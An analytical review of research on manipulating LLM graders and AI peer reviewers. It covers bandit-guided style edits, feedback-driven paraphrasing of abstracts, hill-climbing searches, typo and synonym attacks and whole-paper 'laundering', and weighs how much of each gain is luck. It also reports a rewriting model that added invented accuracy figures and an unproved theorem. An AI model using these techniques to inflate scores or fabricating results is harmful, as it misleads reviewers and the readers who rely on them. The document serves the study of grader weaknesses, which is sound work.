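| Arena-Hard, pointwise | Factual | 2.17 | 3.02 | 3.70 | 3.82 |
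| Arena-Hard, pointwise | Open-ended | 1.25 | 1.66 | 2.18 | 2.27 |
| Arena-Hard, pairwise | Factual | 0.90 | 1.33 | 1.30 | 1.49 |
| Arena-Hard, pairwise | Open-ended | 0.69 | 1.03 | 1.46 | 1.61 |

The learning rule adds very little. BITE beat random edits by 0.04 to 0.19, which is 2% to 13% of its total gain. When Yang and colleagues compared the final answers directly, BITE's answer won or tied against the one produced by random edits 91% of the time, but the average difference in score was only 0.105.

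This isn't surprising, because 25 rounds allow only about three trials of each edit, and BITE starts over with each question. By comparison, Yahoo's dataset for testing LinUCB had over 33 million events. Most of BITE's gain comes from having a variety of edits and keeping the versions that score well, and an author could do both without a bandit algorithm.

A single rewrite for clarity achieved between a third and three-fifths of BITE's gain, so some of the higher scores may be deserved. Human ratings of the edited answers would help separate real improvement from grader bias.

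Some of the gain may be luck, because the search keeps the top scorer. If scores for an unchanged text have a standard deviation of half a point, the best of 25 will be about a point above the average. Repeated rewriting has the same number of chances at a lucky score, so it is a fairer baseline than the original score. BITE beat repeated rewriting by 0.61 to 0.99 points in pointwise grading.

In pointwise grading, the gains were larger for factual questions than for open-ended ones. Yang and colleagues conclude that style affects graders even when correctness should decide the score. But the factual answers' scores probably also had more room to rise. An average gain of 3.82 on a scale that ends at 9 means the original answers averaged at most 5.18.

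### What the theorem guarantees

Yang and colleagues prove a limit on BITE's regret, which is the total reward it loses by not choosing the best edit in every round. They model each reward as

r = xᵀθ_b + noise + m

where m is the misspecification, the part of the reward that a linear formula can't capture. Let d be the length of the list x, K the number of edits, T the number of rounds, and ζ the typical size of m (its root mean square). Leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret is with high probability at most

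dK√T + ζdKT.

The first term grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so its contribution to the average loss per round shrinks, halving when T quadruples. The second term grows in proportion to T, so its contribution stays at ζdK per round however long BITE runs. If the grader's behaviour is far from linear, the theorem does not rule out BITE choosing poor edits indefinitely.

Some misspecification is almost certain. For example, an answer that already has a 9 can't gain from any edit, but x describes the text and doesn't include its score. The theorem also assumes the attacker knows a limit on ζ in advance, which is hard to know for someone else's grader.

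A better proof couldn't remove this problem in general. In *Misspecified Linear Bandits*, Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017) studied a related setting in which all options share one set of weights. They proved that any algorithm with the best possible regret on perfectly linear problems has regret that grows in proportion to T on some problem where a single option departs from the linear pattern. Such an algorithm rarely tries an option that looks bad, so it may never discover that the option is the best. *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2023) shows that efficient learning can fail once the misspecification reaches roughly 1/√d times the gap between the best and second-best options.

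The theorem gives no useful guarantee for 25 rounds. BITE's embedding model produces 384 numbers, so dK is 384 × 8 = 3,072. Even with no noise and no misspecification, the full formula in the proof gives a limit about 28 times the largest regret that the theorem's assumptions allow. The evidence that BITE works is therefore entirely experimental. Regret also adds up the losses from every round, while an author submits only the best version, so it doesn't quite measure what an author cares about.

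### Restyled reviews of AI-written papers

Yang and colleagues also test BITE on scientific peer review, using *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built to evaluate AI agents as researchers. The agents write machine-learning papers on topics from conference workshops, and LLM graders score the papers against a rubric. BITE achieved the highest average score with all five graders.

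| Grader | Original | Repeated rewriting | Random edits | BITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.67 | 6.84 | 7.31 | 7.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.28 | 6.59 | 7.18 | 7.44 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.90 | 8.17 | 8.34 | 8.38 |
| o3-mini | 7.43 | 7.53 | 7.53 | 7.67 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.01 | 6.37 | 6.43 | 6.50 |

The gains were about two points for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini but half a point or less for the other three. Random edits again produced most of these gains.

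Yang and colleagues warn that authors could use BITE to inflate the scores of their own submissions, but the experiment doesn't test that. According to their appendix, they generated reviews of the papers and had BITE restyle the reviews, so the results are about how graders respond to the style of a review. A restyled paper might do better or worse. The papers were also unusual. Chen and colleagues found that coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of cases.

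Several of the edits, such as adding emoji or turning the text into a list of data fields, would look strange in a conference submission anyway, though not in a chatbot's answer.

### Whether an author gets 25 scored attempts

Chatbot developers can easily get that many, because AlpacaEval's questions and grading prompt are public. Running BITE on all 805 answers would take 20,125 calls to the grader, or twice that if each comparison runs in both orders.

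Authors get far fewer chances to test a paper on an official system. AAAI-26 didn't let them submit papers to its AI reviewer in advance, according to AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025). ICML 2026 offered authors feedback from Google's Paper Assistant Tool before the deadline, but each eligible author could use it only once. Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues describe the output as feedback rather than a review in *ICML Experimental Program using Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT)*, and the conference kept it out of the review process.

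ICLR 2027 offered the same tool with a tighter limit. Each paper could go through it only once, so co-authors couldn't pool their vouchers to get several rounds on one paper (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*).

Yang and colleagues imagine a future system in which conferences share one AI reviewer and an author learns what it scores highly over several submissions. An author who submitted to three conferences a year and received one scored review from each would need more than eight years to make 25 attempts, and the organisers would probably have replaced the model long before then.

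An author can get scores much faster from a stand-in grader. Jiang and Ng's *Get detailed AI feedback on your research paper (free!)* invites researchers to submit a paper, edit it and resubmit it. Their website shows a score if the author selects ICLR as the target conference. In their tests, the AI's scores agreed with a human reviewer's about as well as two human reviewers' scores agreed with each other (correlations of 0.42 and 0.41). An author could also build a stand-in from a commercial model, and 25 reviews from it would cost about $1.45. Either way, the author learns what raises the stand-in's scores, but Yang and colleagues found that answers tuned to one grader often failed to raise the score from another.

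## Paraphrased abstracts that raise AI review scores

BITE's peer-review test restyled the reviews, while two studies from 2026 changed only the papers' abstracts. An abstract is short, so a search can try many versions of it. Both searches use the same loop as BITE (edit, score, edit again), but their versions are meant to read like ordinary scientific prose.

### Paraphrasing with feedback

*Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Kaneko, 2026) introduced a search called PAA. One model paraphrases a paper's abstract, and a second model, acting as the reviewer, rates the paper with each paraphrase in place.

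1. The rewriter paraphrases the abstract eight times, with no information about scores.
2. A filter discards paraphrases that drift from the original's meaning or read unnaturally.
3. The program puts each remaining paraphrase into the paper and produces a new PDF. The AI reviewer reviews the PDF eight times, and the average rating is the paraphrase's score.
4. The rewriter sees earlier paraphrases with their scores and writes eight new ones that should score higher.
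5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for 32 rounds. PAA then returns the paraphrase with the highest score from any round.

The rewriter learns only from the examples in its prompt, so an author doesn't have to train a model and needs only black-box access to the reviewer. The search takes 32 × 8 × 8 = 2,048 reviews per paper.

The filter accepts a paraphrase only if its perplexity is at most 1.2 times the original's and its BERTScore, which compares two texts through the embeddings of their words, is at least 0.85. The BERTScore limit may be loose. *Breaking the Reviewer* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports an average BERTScore of 0.847 between human reviews of unrelated papers, so two abstracts that make different claims could probably pass. But human raters found PAA's abstracts about as faithful as ordinary paraphrases, which is better evidence than the BERTScore that the abstracts keep their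 meaning.

Kaneko collected 128 papers for each of five conferences on machine learning and language processing. Each paper used the conference's template, but the conference had not accepted it, and the AI reviewers had given it less than half the maximum score. The reviewers were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4. These three models and two open ones, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3, rewrote the abstracts. The table shows average ratings, with the range across rewriters.

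| Conference form (scale) | Original | PAA, rewriter saw the abstract | PAA, rewriter saw the full paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACL (1–5) | 2.1 | 2.8–3.5 | 3.2–3.8 |
| NeurIPS (1–6) | 2.3 | 2.9–4.5 | 4.4–4.8 |
| ICML (1–5) | 1.9 | 3.0–3.6 | 3.2–3.7 |
| ICLR (0–10) | 4.2 | 5.2–6.0 | 6.2–6.4 |
| AAAI (1–8) | 3.0 | 4.4–5.4 | 5.3–5.7 |

Kaneko's table labels the last two columns the other way round. Its labels are evidently swapped, because OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 couldn't read PDFs and saw only the abstract, yet their scores appear in the column labelled as full-paper. Kaneko's conclusion in the text, that seeing the full paper helps the rewriter, is right.

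For ICLR, Kaneko also compared the AI ratings with the papers' published human scores. The AI ratings were 0.4 points lower than the human scores with the original abstracts, and roughly one to two points higher after PAA.

### Climbing from the best version so far

PAA's rewriter paraphrases the original abstract every time, using earlier attempts as examples. Li and colleagues, at the University of Oxford, used a simpler search in June 2026. In each round, a model writes four new versions of the current abstract, and the AI reviewer reviews the paper six times with each one. If the best version gets a higher average rating than the current abstract, it replaces that abstract in the next round. Average scores for soundness, presentation and contribution break ties.

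Five rounds produce 20 rewrites and take 120 reviews, about a seventeenth of PAA's number. Li and colleagues ran this search with three strategies:

- **Meaning-preserving:** the model rewords the abstract without adding, removing, strengthening or softening anything. It then checks its own versions for equivalence and drops those that fail.
- **Rewriting:** the model writes a new abstract from the old one and a summary of the whole paper. The content may differ from the old abstract's but has to match the paper.
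- **Overclaiming:** the model presents the contribution as more important. Li and colleagues describe this as exaggeration that may not reflect the paper, but their instructions also told the model to avoid exaggerated and unjustified claims, so the strategy is milder than its name.

The meaning-preserving search with GPT 5.4 Mini used eight versions per round, which doubled its cost to 240 reviews.

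The main test used 80 rejected papers, because their authors have the most to gain. Half were human-written submissions to ICLR 2025, split evenly between borderline and clear rejections. The other half were AI-generated papers from Agents4Science. GPT 5.4 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, both small, cheap models run with little reasoning, each served as both rewriter and reviewer.

Li and colleagues significantly raised the ratings of about 38% of papers by using the best of the three strategies for each. Those papers gained an average of 1.31 points on a 10-point scale with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini. Rewriting was the most successful single strategy with both reviewers, by a wider margin with GPT 5.4 Mini.

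Li and colleagues say that optimising an abstract takes about five minutes and costs about $1, or less than a cent per review. At that price, PAA's 2,048 reviews would cost about $17. But the 38% comes from running all three searches, which takes 360 reviews with Gemini and 480 with GPT 5.4 Mini. If the dollar covers one search, the 38% result costs $3 or $4 per paper, which is still trivial for most authors.

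### How much luck adds to the winner

Like BITE, both searches keep the highest-scoring version, so some of the apparent gain is luck. Suppose an author tries 20 rewrites that have no real effect and gets six reviews of each, and that ratings for the same text have a standard deviation of 0.7. (Li and colleagues give an example of a noisy set of eight ratings with a standard deviation of 0.64.) The average of six reviews then has a standard deviation of 0.7/√6, or about 0.29. The largest of 20 random draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The best of the 20 rewrites will therefore score, on average, about 1.87 × 0.7/√6 = 0.53 points above the original by chance alone.

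The same calculation gives the gain from luck alone in each search:

| Search | Rewrites tried | Reviews of each | Apparent gain from luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, main setting | 20 | 6 | 0.53 |
| Li and colleagues, meaning-preserving with GPT 5.4 Mini | 40 | 6 | 0.62 |
| PAA | 256 | 8 | 0.70 |

Extra reviews of each version shrink the error, but extra versions give luck more chances, so PAA's 2,048 reviews buy no protection.

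To avoid counting abstracts that won the search by luck, Li and colleagues collected fresh reviews afterward, eight of each version. A rewrite succeeded only if its average rating was higher and the difference was significant on a rank test. This test puts all 16 ratings in order and checks whether those for the new abstract are higher than chance would explain. With a significance level of 5%, about one in 20 rewrites with no real effect would still pass.

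The best-of-three figure is weaker evidence because each paper gets three chances to pass, and Li and colleagues describe no correction for that. If the three tests were independent and paraphrasing had no real effect, 1 − 0.95³ = 14% of papers would still pass at least once. That is about 11 of the 80 papers, compared with the roughly 30 (38%) that passed. Luck could account for a little over a third of the successes at worst. The true share is probably lower because all three tests likely use the same eight reviews of the original, so an unusually harsh set would help all three strategies on the same paper.

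Li and colleagues also report that the best of three paraphrases raised the average rating, by any amount, for more than 60% of papers. This figure alone is not evidence of an effect. If paraphrasing did nothing, the average ratings of the original and the three paraphrases would be four draws from the same distribution. The original would then have the highest rating only a quarter of the time, so the best paraphrase would beat it for up to 75% of papers, depending on the number of ties.

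The average gains of 1.31 for Gemini and 0.88 for GPT 5.4 Mini exclude the 62% of papers for which the attack failed. If those papers gained nothing on average, the gain across all papers would be about 0.50 for Gemini and 0.33 for GPT 5.4 Mini.

Counting only significant successes also inflates the measured effect. With eight reviews on each side and a standard deviation of 0.7, a paper needs a measured gain of roughly 0.58 points to pass the test. Suppose every paper really gained exactly half a point. About 41% would pass because chance raised their measured gain, and the average measured gain among them would be 0.83. That is very close to what Li and colleagues found with GPT 5.4 Mini, so their figures fit a modest effect on every paper about as well as a large effect on a minority of papers.

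It is harder to judge how well Kaneko's results are protected against luck. PAA returns the highest-scoring of 256 paraphrases, and the reported scores are averages over three runs, but the paper does not say whether those runs were fresh reviews of the selected paraphrase. If they weren't, luck accounts for about 0.7 points of the ICLR gains when the standard deviation is 0.7, and a full point when it is 1. A standard deviation of 1 is quite possible because Kaneko's version of the ICLR form allows only six ratings, two points apart. Luck could then account for all of the smallest gain on that form, which was exactly one point, with Qwen 3 as the rewriter.

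Two other results suggest that PAA's gains are mostly real. Kaneko also tested a baseline that generated the same number of paraphrases without feedback, and the baseline raised scores by only 0.2 to 0.5 on the NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI forms. Kaneko doesn't specify whether the baseline also kept its highest-scoring paraphrase. If it did, it had the same chance to benefit from luck, and the rest of PAA's gain came from the feedback. PAA's abstracts also raised scores from AI reviewers that had taken no part in the search, which luck in the search can't explain.

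Selection may have inflated Kaneko's gains in another way. The dataset contains only papers with low AI scores, and some of those scores were low by chance. Such papers tend to score higher when a model reviews them again, even with no changes to the text.

### Papers first rated "reject", and published ones

The search worked best on papers to which the AI reviewer had given low scores. Among papers with an original average below 4, the best of three succeeded for more than half, with an average gain of at least 1.25 points. Among borderline papers, with averages from 4 up to 7, it succeeded for less than 30% and gained around 0.75 points.

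Li and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers are especially unstable on papers they first judge unfavourably. The rating scale explains part of the difference in gains. The ICLR form describes ratings of 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10, so moving up one level from "reject" adds two points, while moving from just below the acceptance threshold to just above it adds one. But the spacing can't explain the higher success rate, because a rank test ignores the size of each step.

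*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern without any search. Two models rewrote 120 ICLR 2026 papers in full, changing one aspect of the rhetoric at a time. Low original scores tended to rise, and high ones tended to fall. But the study's 42,396 reviews amount to only about one for each combination of paper version, reviewer and review instructions. With single scores, luck alone could produce this pattern, as it may have in Kaneko's dataset. The Oxford team averaged eight reviews, which leaves an error of only about a quarter of a point, so luck explains little of their result.

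Scores for published papers were harder to raise. Li and colleagues tested the rewriting strategy on 20 medical papers from *Nature Communications*, using the journal's own review criteria. It succeeded for 20% of them with Gemini 3 Flash, with an average gain of 0.66, and for 5% with GPT 5.4 Mini. The 5% is one paper, which is the number that would pass by chance.

Li and colleagues suggest that the result was weaker for the journal papers because they were longer. They were about twice as long as the conference papers, so the abstract made up 1.5% of the text, compared with 3.5%. But the journal papers had also passed peer review, while all the conference papers had failed it. If the scores of well-rated papers are harder to raise, as the borderline group suggests, quality could explain the weaker result just as well as length.

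An author may also be able to get a bigger gain by running a longer search. Li and colleagues took one paper on which the Gemini search had failed and ran the search for 50 rounds, with eight reviews of each version. The rating rose by about one point, on top of an earlier half-point. This is weak evidence that a longer search helps, because it comes from only one paper and, with 200 versions to choose from, luck could produce an apparent gain of around 0.7 points.

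### Typos, synonyms and biblical prose

*Breaking the Reviewer* reports much higher success rates from small edits throughout the paper under review. Lin and colleagues first had the AI reviewer review the unchanged paper. An algorithm then looked for passages that shared sequences of words or characters with the review, on the theory that the reviewer had relied on them. Five standard attack programs edited those passages. Two added typos or stray punctuation, two replaced words with near-synonyms, and one rewrote sentences in the style of the Bible.

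The reviewers were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Small 3.1. Each scored a paper from 1 to 10 on eight aspects, including originality, clarity and impact. Lin and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the sum of the eight scores rose by at least one point. The attacks succeeded for 71% to 92% of papers in a dataset of 523 ICLR submissions, depending on the program and the reviewer.

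One point out of a possible 80 is a very low threshold. The average rise was 2.4 to 4.7 points, or 0.3 to 0.6 points per aspect. The programs used 25 to 69 queries per paper and kept the version with the largest increase. Lin and colleagues do not describe any new reviews of that version.

Luck alone could produce figures like these. Suppose an unchanged paper's total score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, which requires little more than one aspect score moving up or down a step. The best of 50 useless edits would then score 2.2 points above the average, and about 87% of papers would count as successes. Lin and colleagues set the temperature to 0.3, which reduces the variation but doesn't remove it. Their significance test can't rule out luck, because it compares the scores after the best edits have been selected.

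The type of edit hardly mattered, which is also suspicious. With GPT-4o-mini, the success rate was between 85% and 89% for every program, from stray punctuation to biblical prose. This could happen if any small change to the text shifts the reviewer's scores, or if the search mostly picks out random variation in the scores. Reviewing each unchanged paper ten times would have shown which explanation was right.

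Some of the edits also changed the meaning. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, a synonym program replaced "implicit" with "explicit" in a claim about relation discovery.

### Revising a whole paper to satisfy an AI review

An author can avoid the selection problem by not searching. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues gave a model a paper's full source text and an AI review of it, and asked for a new version that would earn a higher score. They call this "paper laundering", and it takes one pass and costs about 25 cents per paper.

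They tested it on 60 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 papers, using four versions of the instructions, two rewriting models (GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4) and three reviewers (those two and Claude Sonnet 4.5). Across all 24 combinations, the average score rose by 0.45 points on a 10-point scale. This average includes papers whose scores fell, so it isn't comparable with the Oxford team's 1.31 and 0.88. The rough figures of 0.50 and 0.33 for all the Oxford papers are a fairer comparison. On that basis, one rewrite of the whole paper may raise the score about as much as a search over the abstract.

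Baumann and colleagues attribute the gain to stylistic changes, but they also found changes in content when they compared the old and new versions of five papers that had gained at least a point. Most changes were stylistic, such as a more confident abstract or a longer list of contributions. But one paper had a new experiment with invented accuracy figures, and another had a new theorem with no proof. The instructions encouraged this by telling the model to address every weakness in the review and add missing content, though it had no way to run an experiment.

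The 0.45 therefore reflects both better wording and fabrication, and Baumann and colleagues don't separate the two. An AI reviewer that rewards a fabricated experiment has a serious weakness, but a human reviewer without access to the data might reward it too.

Li, Wang and colleagues better isolate the effect of wording, because they told their rewriters to keep the methods, results and reported values. Averaged over five AI reviewers, six aspects of rhetoric and two sets of review instructions, a favourable rewrite raised the score by 0.16 points and an unfavourable one lowered it by 0.14. The best combination raised it by 0.93. Combining all six favourable changes raised scores substantially when Claude Opus 4.8 did the rewriting, but hardly at all when GPT-5.5 did.

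They also found that a second rewrite guided by an AI review did not consistently beat a second rewrite without one. In PAA, by contrast, paraphrases written with feedback scored far higher than those written without it. PAA's rewriter had 32 rounds of scores to learn from, and PAA kept the best of 256 versions, while the guided rewrite had only a review.

### Whether a better abstract deserves a better score

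Some abstracts are bad, and if a rewrite makes clear what the paper found, a reviewer who had missed the point may be right to raise the score. This objection applies most to the Oxford team's rewriting strategy, which worked best. The team gave the model a summary of the whole paper and told it to improve clarity and precision and to avoid hype. PAA also worked better when the rewriter had seen the full paper, as one would expect if a well-informed writer produces a more informative abstract.

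Other results are harder to explain this way. Li and colleagues had the AI reviewers score soundness, presentation and contribution separately, from 1 to 4. The scores for soundness and contribution rose more than the score for presentation, which is the one a clearer abstract should mainly improve. The reviewers also received the rest of the paper each time, and its experiments and evidence hadn't changed. A good abstract might help a reader see why the evidence supports the claims, but it doesn't improve the experiments.

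The meaning-preserving strategy also succeeded for some papers, although its instructions ruled out any change in claims, emphasis or qualifications. In one example, the rating rose from 3, a clear rejection, to 6, just above the acceptance threshold, after a rewrite that used synonyms and a different sentence structure. The new review listed fewer weaknesses and praised the strengths more warmly, though these changes in wording probably did not make the paper that much better.

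Li and colleagues also measured the abstracts' perplexity with an older language model, GPT-2 XL. The rewriting strategy made abstracts slightly less predictable, and the other two made no obvious difference. They conclude that the gains did not come from more readable prose. This argument is weaker because perplexity measures predictability, not clarity. A sentence full of specific findings can be clearer than a vague one and also less predictable.

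Li, Wang and colleagues ran a more direct test by changing each aspect of a paper's rhetoric in both directions. Simpler vocabulary and syntax raised the score by 0.01 on average, and more sophisticated language raised it by 0.02. Emphasizing the reported results more raised the score by 0.29, and emphasizing them less lowered it by 0.30. Bolder claims of novelty raised it by 0.19, and more cautious ones lowered it by 0.35. The scores therefore depended much more on how strongly the paper argued for its own importance than on how readable its prose was.

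Baumann and colleagues reply to the objection that their rewriting adds no experiments and targets the AI reviewer's preferences. They also say that even real gains in clarity have a drawback, because the rewritten papers' abstracts and introductions became 6.5% more similar to one another.

The best test would have human experts score both versions of a paper without knowing which is which, but none of these studies did that. Kaneko's raters compared the meaning and naturalness of abstracts but did not judge the papers. Baumann and colleagues included AI reviews of their own paper in its appendix, and GPT-5.1's review lists the lack of a blind human comparison as a weakness.

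## Why wording moves a grader, and whether a rewrite works on another one

Rewording an abstract can raise a paper's score even though the experiments stay the same. Li and colleagues call the underlying weakness a sensitivity mismatch, meaning that the AI reviewer responds to differences between texts that expert reviewers would ignore. In their threat model, the original text x has a rewrite x′ whose score f(x′) is much higher than f(x), while the expert verdict V(x′) stays about the same as V(x).

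A grader can have this weakness and still agree well with experts. Suppose its score is f(x) = V(x) + g(x), where V is the expert verdict and g is the points the grader adds or subtracts for wording. Suppose also that, across different papers, V and g are unrelated and have standard deviations of 2 points and 0.5 points. The grader's scores then correlate with the expert verdict at 0.97. But V barely changes between rewrites of one paper, so an author who keeps the highest-scoring rewrite is selecting almost entirely for g. If g varies as much between rewrites as between papers, the best of 20 rewrites gains about 0.9 points on average. Unlike a gain from a lucky review, this one remains when the same grader scores the paper again.

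The mismatch describes the problem but doesn't explain it, because it doesn't identify which features of the wording make up g. Li and colleagues also assumed that experts would ignore the changes, without asking any.

### Length, italics and framing

Yang and colleagues looked for those features with a regression. For each of their five graders, they took the answers from all the attack runs and fitted

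Δs = β₀ + β₁Δf₁ + … + β₁₈Δf₁₈ + error,

where Δs is the change in score from the original answer and each Δf is the change in one of 18 style features, such as the number of tokens, list items or emoji. A positive β means that scores rose with that feature when the other features stayed the same.

All five graders gave higher scores to longer text and to text with more italics. The pattern for other features varied by grader. For example, text with more special characters scored higher with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B (β of about 0.25) but lower with o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Yang and colleagues call each grader's set of coefficients its "vulnerability fingerprint".

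The shared preferences for length and italics may both be partly side effects of how BITE works. BITE's pool keeps only high scorers, so an answer that has stayed in the pool for many rounds tends to be both longer and higher-scoring, whether or not length itself affects the score. BITE's template for an invented citation puts the book's title in italics, so a grader that rewards citations could appear to reward italics. The regression has a separate feature for citations, but it counts patterns such as a bracketed number or a name with a year, and may miss the longer format that BITE uses.

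LLM graders don't always prefer longer text. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* found that duplicating text in exam answers generally lowered LLM scores. When Yang and colleagues subtracted the part of each score that simple features predicted, BITE's answers kept nearly all of their lead, so those features explain little of BITE's success.

The evidence that framing matters is better for scientific papers. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* used a program that could rewrite a paper's abstract, introduction, related work, discussion and conclusion, and rephrase its methods, but couldn't change the data, tables, figures, equations or proofs. In each of up to eight rounds, the program read the AI reviews, chose from more than 20 strategies, edited the paper and collected new reviews. Scores rose by an average of 1.21 points out of 10 across three reviewer models, and 75.1% of papers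 gained at least one point.

Some of that gain comes from the luck of keeping the best version, but luck wouldn't explain why some kinds of edit worked better than others. Repositioning the related work and expanding the discussion did much better than polishing sentences, reformatting tables or adding algorithm boxes. Highlighting strengths reliably made the reviews more favourable, while attempts to explain away weaknesses often backfired. The reviewers also sometimes treated a limitation as resolved when the paper had only discussed it. These results fit Li, Wang and colleagues' finding that emphasis on results and novelty affected scores far more than vocabulary did.

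### A preference for model-written text

Another proposed cause is self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own text or text from its own family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work linking self-preference to perplexity. On this account, a grader gives higher scores to text that is predictable to it, and its own text is very predictable. The paper also cites a study that found graders favour models that behave like them, so the effect may extend beyond a model's own output.

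Kaneko tested self-preference by comparing a reviewer model's own paraphrases with those from other models. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 gave clearly larger gains to their own paraphrases, and Gemini 2.5 gave slightly larger ones. The other models included OLMo 3 and Qwen 3, which are much smaller, so part of the difference may reflect how well each model writes.

In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) studied the same effect in job applications. They removed the short summary from each of 2,245 résumés that people had written before chatbots were common. Nine models then wrote new summaries from the rest of each résumé. Each model chose between its own summary and the applicant's, seeing only the two summaries, in random order.

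After Xu and colleagues adjusted for length, tone and other measurable features, the five largest models showed a self-preference of 67% to 82%, which is the difference between how often a model chose its own summary and how often it chose the applicant's. GPT-4o's 82% corresponds to choosing its own summary 91% of the time and the applicant's 9%.

Xu and colleagues also simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Each pool contained five applicants' own summaries and the model's version of each, and the model picked four for interviews. Its own versions were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. Real applicants also differ in their qualifications, so wording would matter less in real hiring.

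The models' summaries may have been better, since some applicants had written only a few words. To check this, Xu and colleagues had 18 people compare summaries without knowing who wrote them. The models still chose their own summaries in cases where people preferred the applicant's. In another test, the models only polished the applicant's summary, which is closer to what most authors would do. The preference was generally weaker but still exceeded 90% for some models.

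The résumé study gives much stronger evidence that models prefer model-written text than that they prefer their own. When two models' summaries competed, GPT-4o chose DeepSeek-V3's more often than its own. When human judgements were used to measure quality, no model significantly preferred its own summaries to another model's. An applicant might therefore gain as much from using a different model from the employer's as from using the same one, but Xu and colleagues didn't test how GPT-4o chooses between a summary written by the applicant and one written by DeepSeek-V3.

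*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026) argues that much apparent self-preference is uncertainty. A grader that got a question wrong may also be unable to tell which of two answers is right, so it will sometimes choose its own wrong answer by guessing. The paper's control replaces the grader's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the grader chooses that answer just as often, authorship does not explain its choice.

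This control removed most of the effect. On AlpacaEval questions where Llama 3.1 8B had given the worse answer, it gave its own answer a 39.1% chance of winning, only 6.8 percentage points more than it gave another model's inferior answer. Half of the results that Roytburg and colleagues re-examined lost statistical significance. Their introduction attributes 89.6% of measured self-preference to uncertainty, but the abstract applies the same number to the results that stayed significant, so it is safer to rely on the figures for individual models.

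Some self-preference remained, and it was stronger in larger models. In the Qwen2.5 family, the remaining effect on AlpacaEval was zero or slightly negative for the three smallest models, then 4.9 points at 7 billion parameters, 9.2 at 14 billion and 11.9 at 32 billion. Xu and colleagues also found stronger self-preference in larger models.

If AI reviewers prefer model-written prose, human-written papers should gain more from a rewrite than model-written ones. Li and colleagues found that two of their three strategies, rewriting and meaning-preserving paraphrase, succeeded much more often on human-written papers. Among papers with low initial scores, the third strategy, overclaiming, succeeded more often on AI-written papers. These comparisons are weak because one of the four groups had only about 12 samples and the human-written and AI-written papers came from different conferences.

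### Preferences that spread through training data

Many developers train a new model on text from an older one. If the older model, or a closely related one, later grades the new model, it may favour the style the new model learned from that text. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named and measured this effect in *Preference Leakage*.

They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a small "student" model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged pairs of students. For two judges, the leakage score measures how much more often each picks its own student than the two pick that student on average, as a percentage of that average. For example, if each judge picks its own student 60% of the time and the other judge picks that student 40% of the time, the average is 50% and the score is (60 − 50)/50 = 20%.

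With Mistral 7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for the pair GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. The score measures disagreement between two judges, so GPT-4o and Llama could still be biased if they favour the same style.

Leakage was weaker when the judge and the model that wrote the training data were less closely related:

| Relation between the judge and the source of the training data | Leakage score |
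|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Source itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, similar generation | 8.9% |
| Same family, older generation | 2.8% |

The judges favour their own students' answers, apparently without recognising them. They did about as well as guessing when asked to identify their own student's answers. A small classifier could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time, so the students had distinct styles. When Li, Sun and colleagues used another model to neutralise the style of the answers, the leakage score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Neutralising the format had almost the same effect.

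These experiments show that leakage can happen. It is still a hypothesis that leakage explains the preferences of commercial graders, because developers rarely disclose their training data. Yang and colleagues use leakage to explain why, in their transfer tests, answers tuned on Qwen3-235B worked relatively well on other graders, but answers tuned on other graders rarely worked on Qwen. They suggest that the other models learned from Qwen's output. A simpler possibility is that BITE's gains were largest with Qwen, so the answers tuned on it had already changed more.

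### How well rewrites transfer

Shared preferences should let a rewrite tuned on one grader work on another. Three studies tested this and seem to disagree.

| Search | What it changed | Measure | Result on a different grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAA | Abstracts, by paraphrasing | Average score of all papers | 3.2–3.8, compared with 2.7 originally and 4.2–4.5 on the reviewer used for tuning |
| Oxford search | Abstracts, by paraphrasing, rewriting or overclaiming | Share of papers with a significant rise, and the average gain of those papers | Fewer successes, similar gains |
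| BITE | Chatbot answers, by restyling | Share of successful answers that also succeed on the new grader | Low for most pairs of graders |

PAA's figures are the easiest to interpret because they include every paper, although they average across five review forms with different scales. The gain was 1.5 to 1.8 points on the reviewer used for tuning and 0.5 to 1.1 on the others, so 31% to 61% of the gain transferred.

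That range could understate or overstate what the search achieves on an unfamiliar reviewer. Some of the apparent loss may arise because the winning paraphrase won partly through a lucky score, which a different reviewer is unlikely to repeat. But ordinary paraphrases with no tuning gained about 0.4 points on four of the five forms. The smallest transferred gain was only 0.5, so in that case the tuning may have added almost nothing on the new reviewers.

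Kaneko also argues that authors don't need to know the reviewer, because OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 raised scores without being reviewers themselves. But both models received scores from the actual reviewer during the search, so their success shows only that the writing model can differ from the reviewer.

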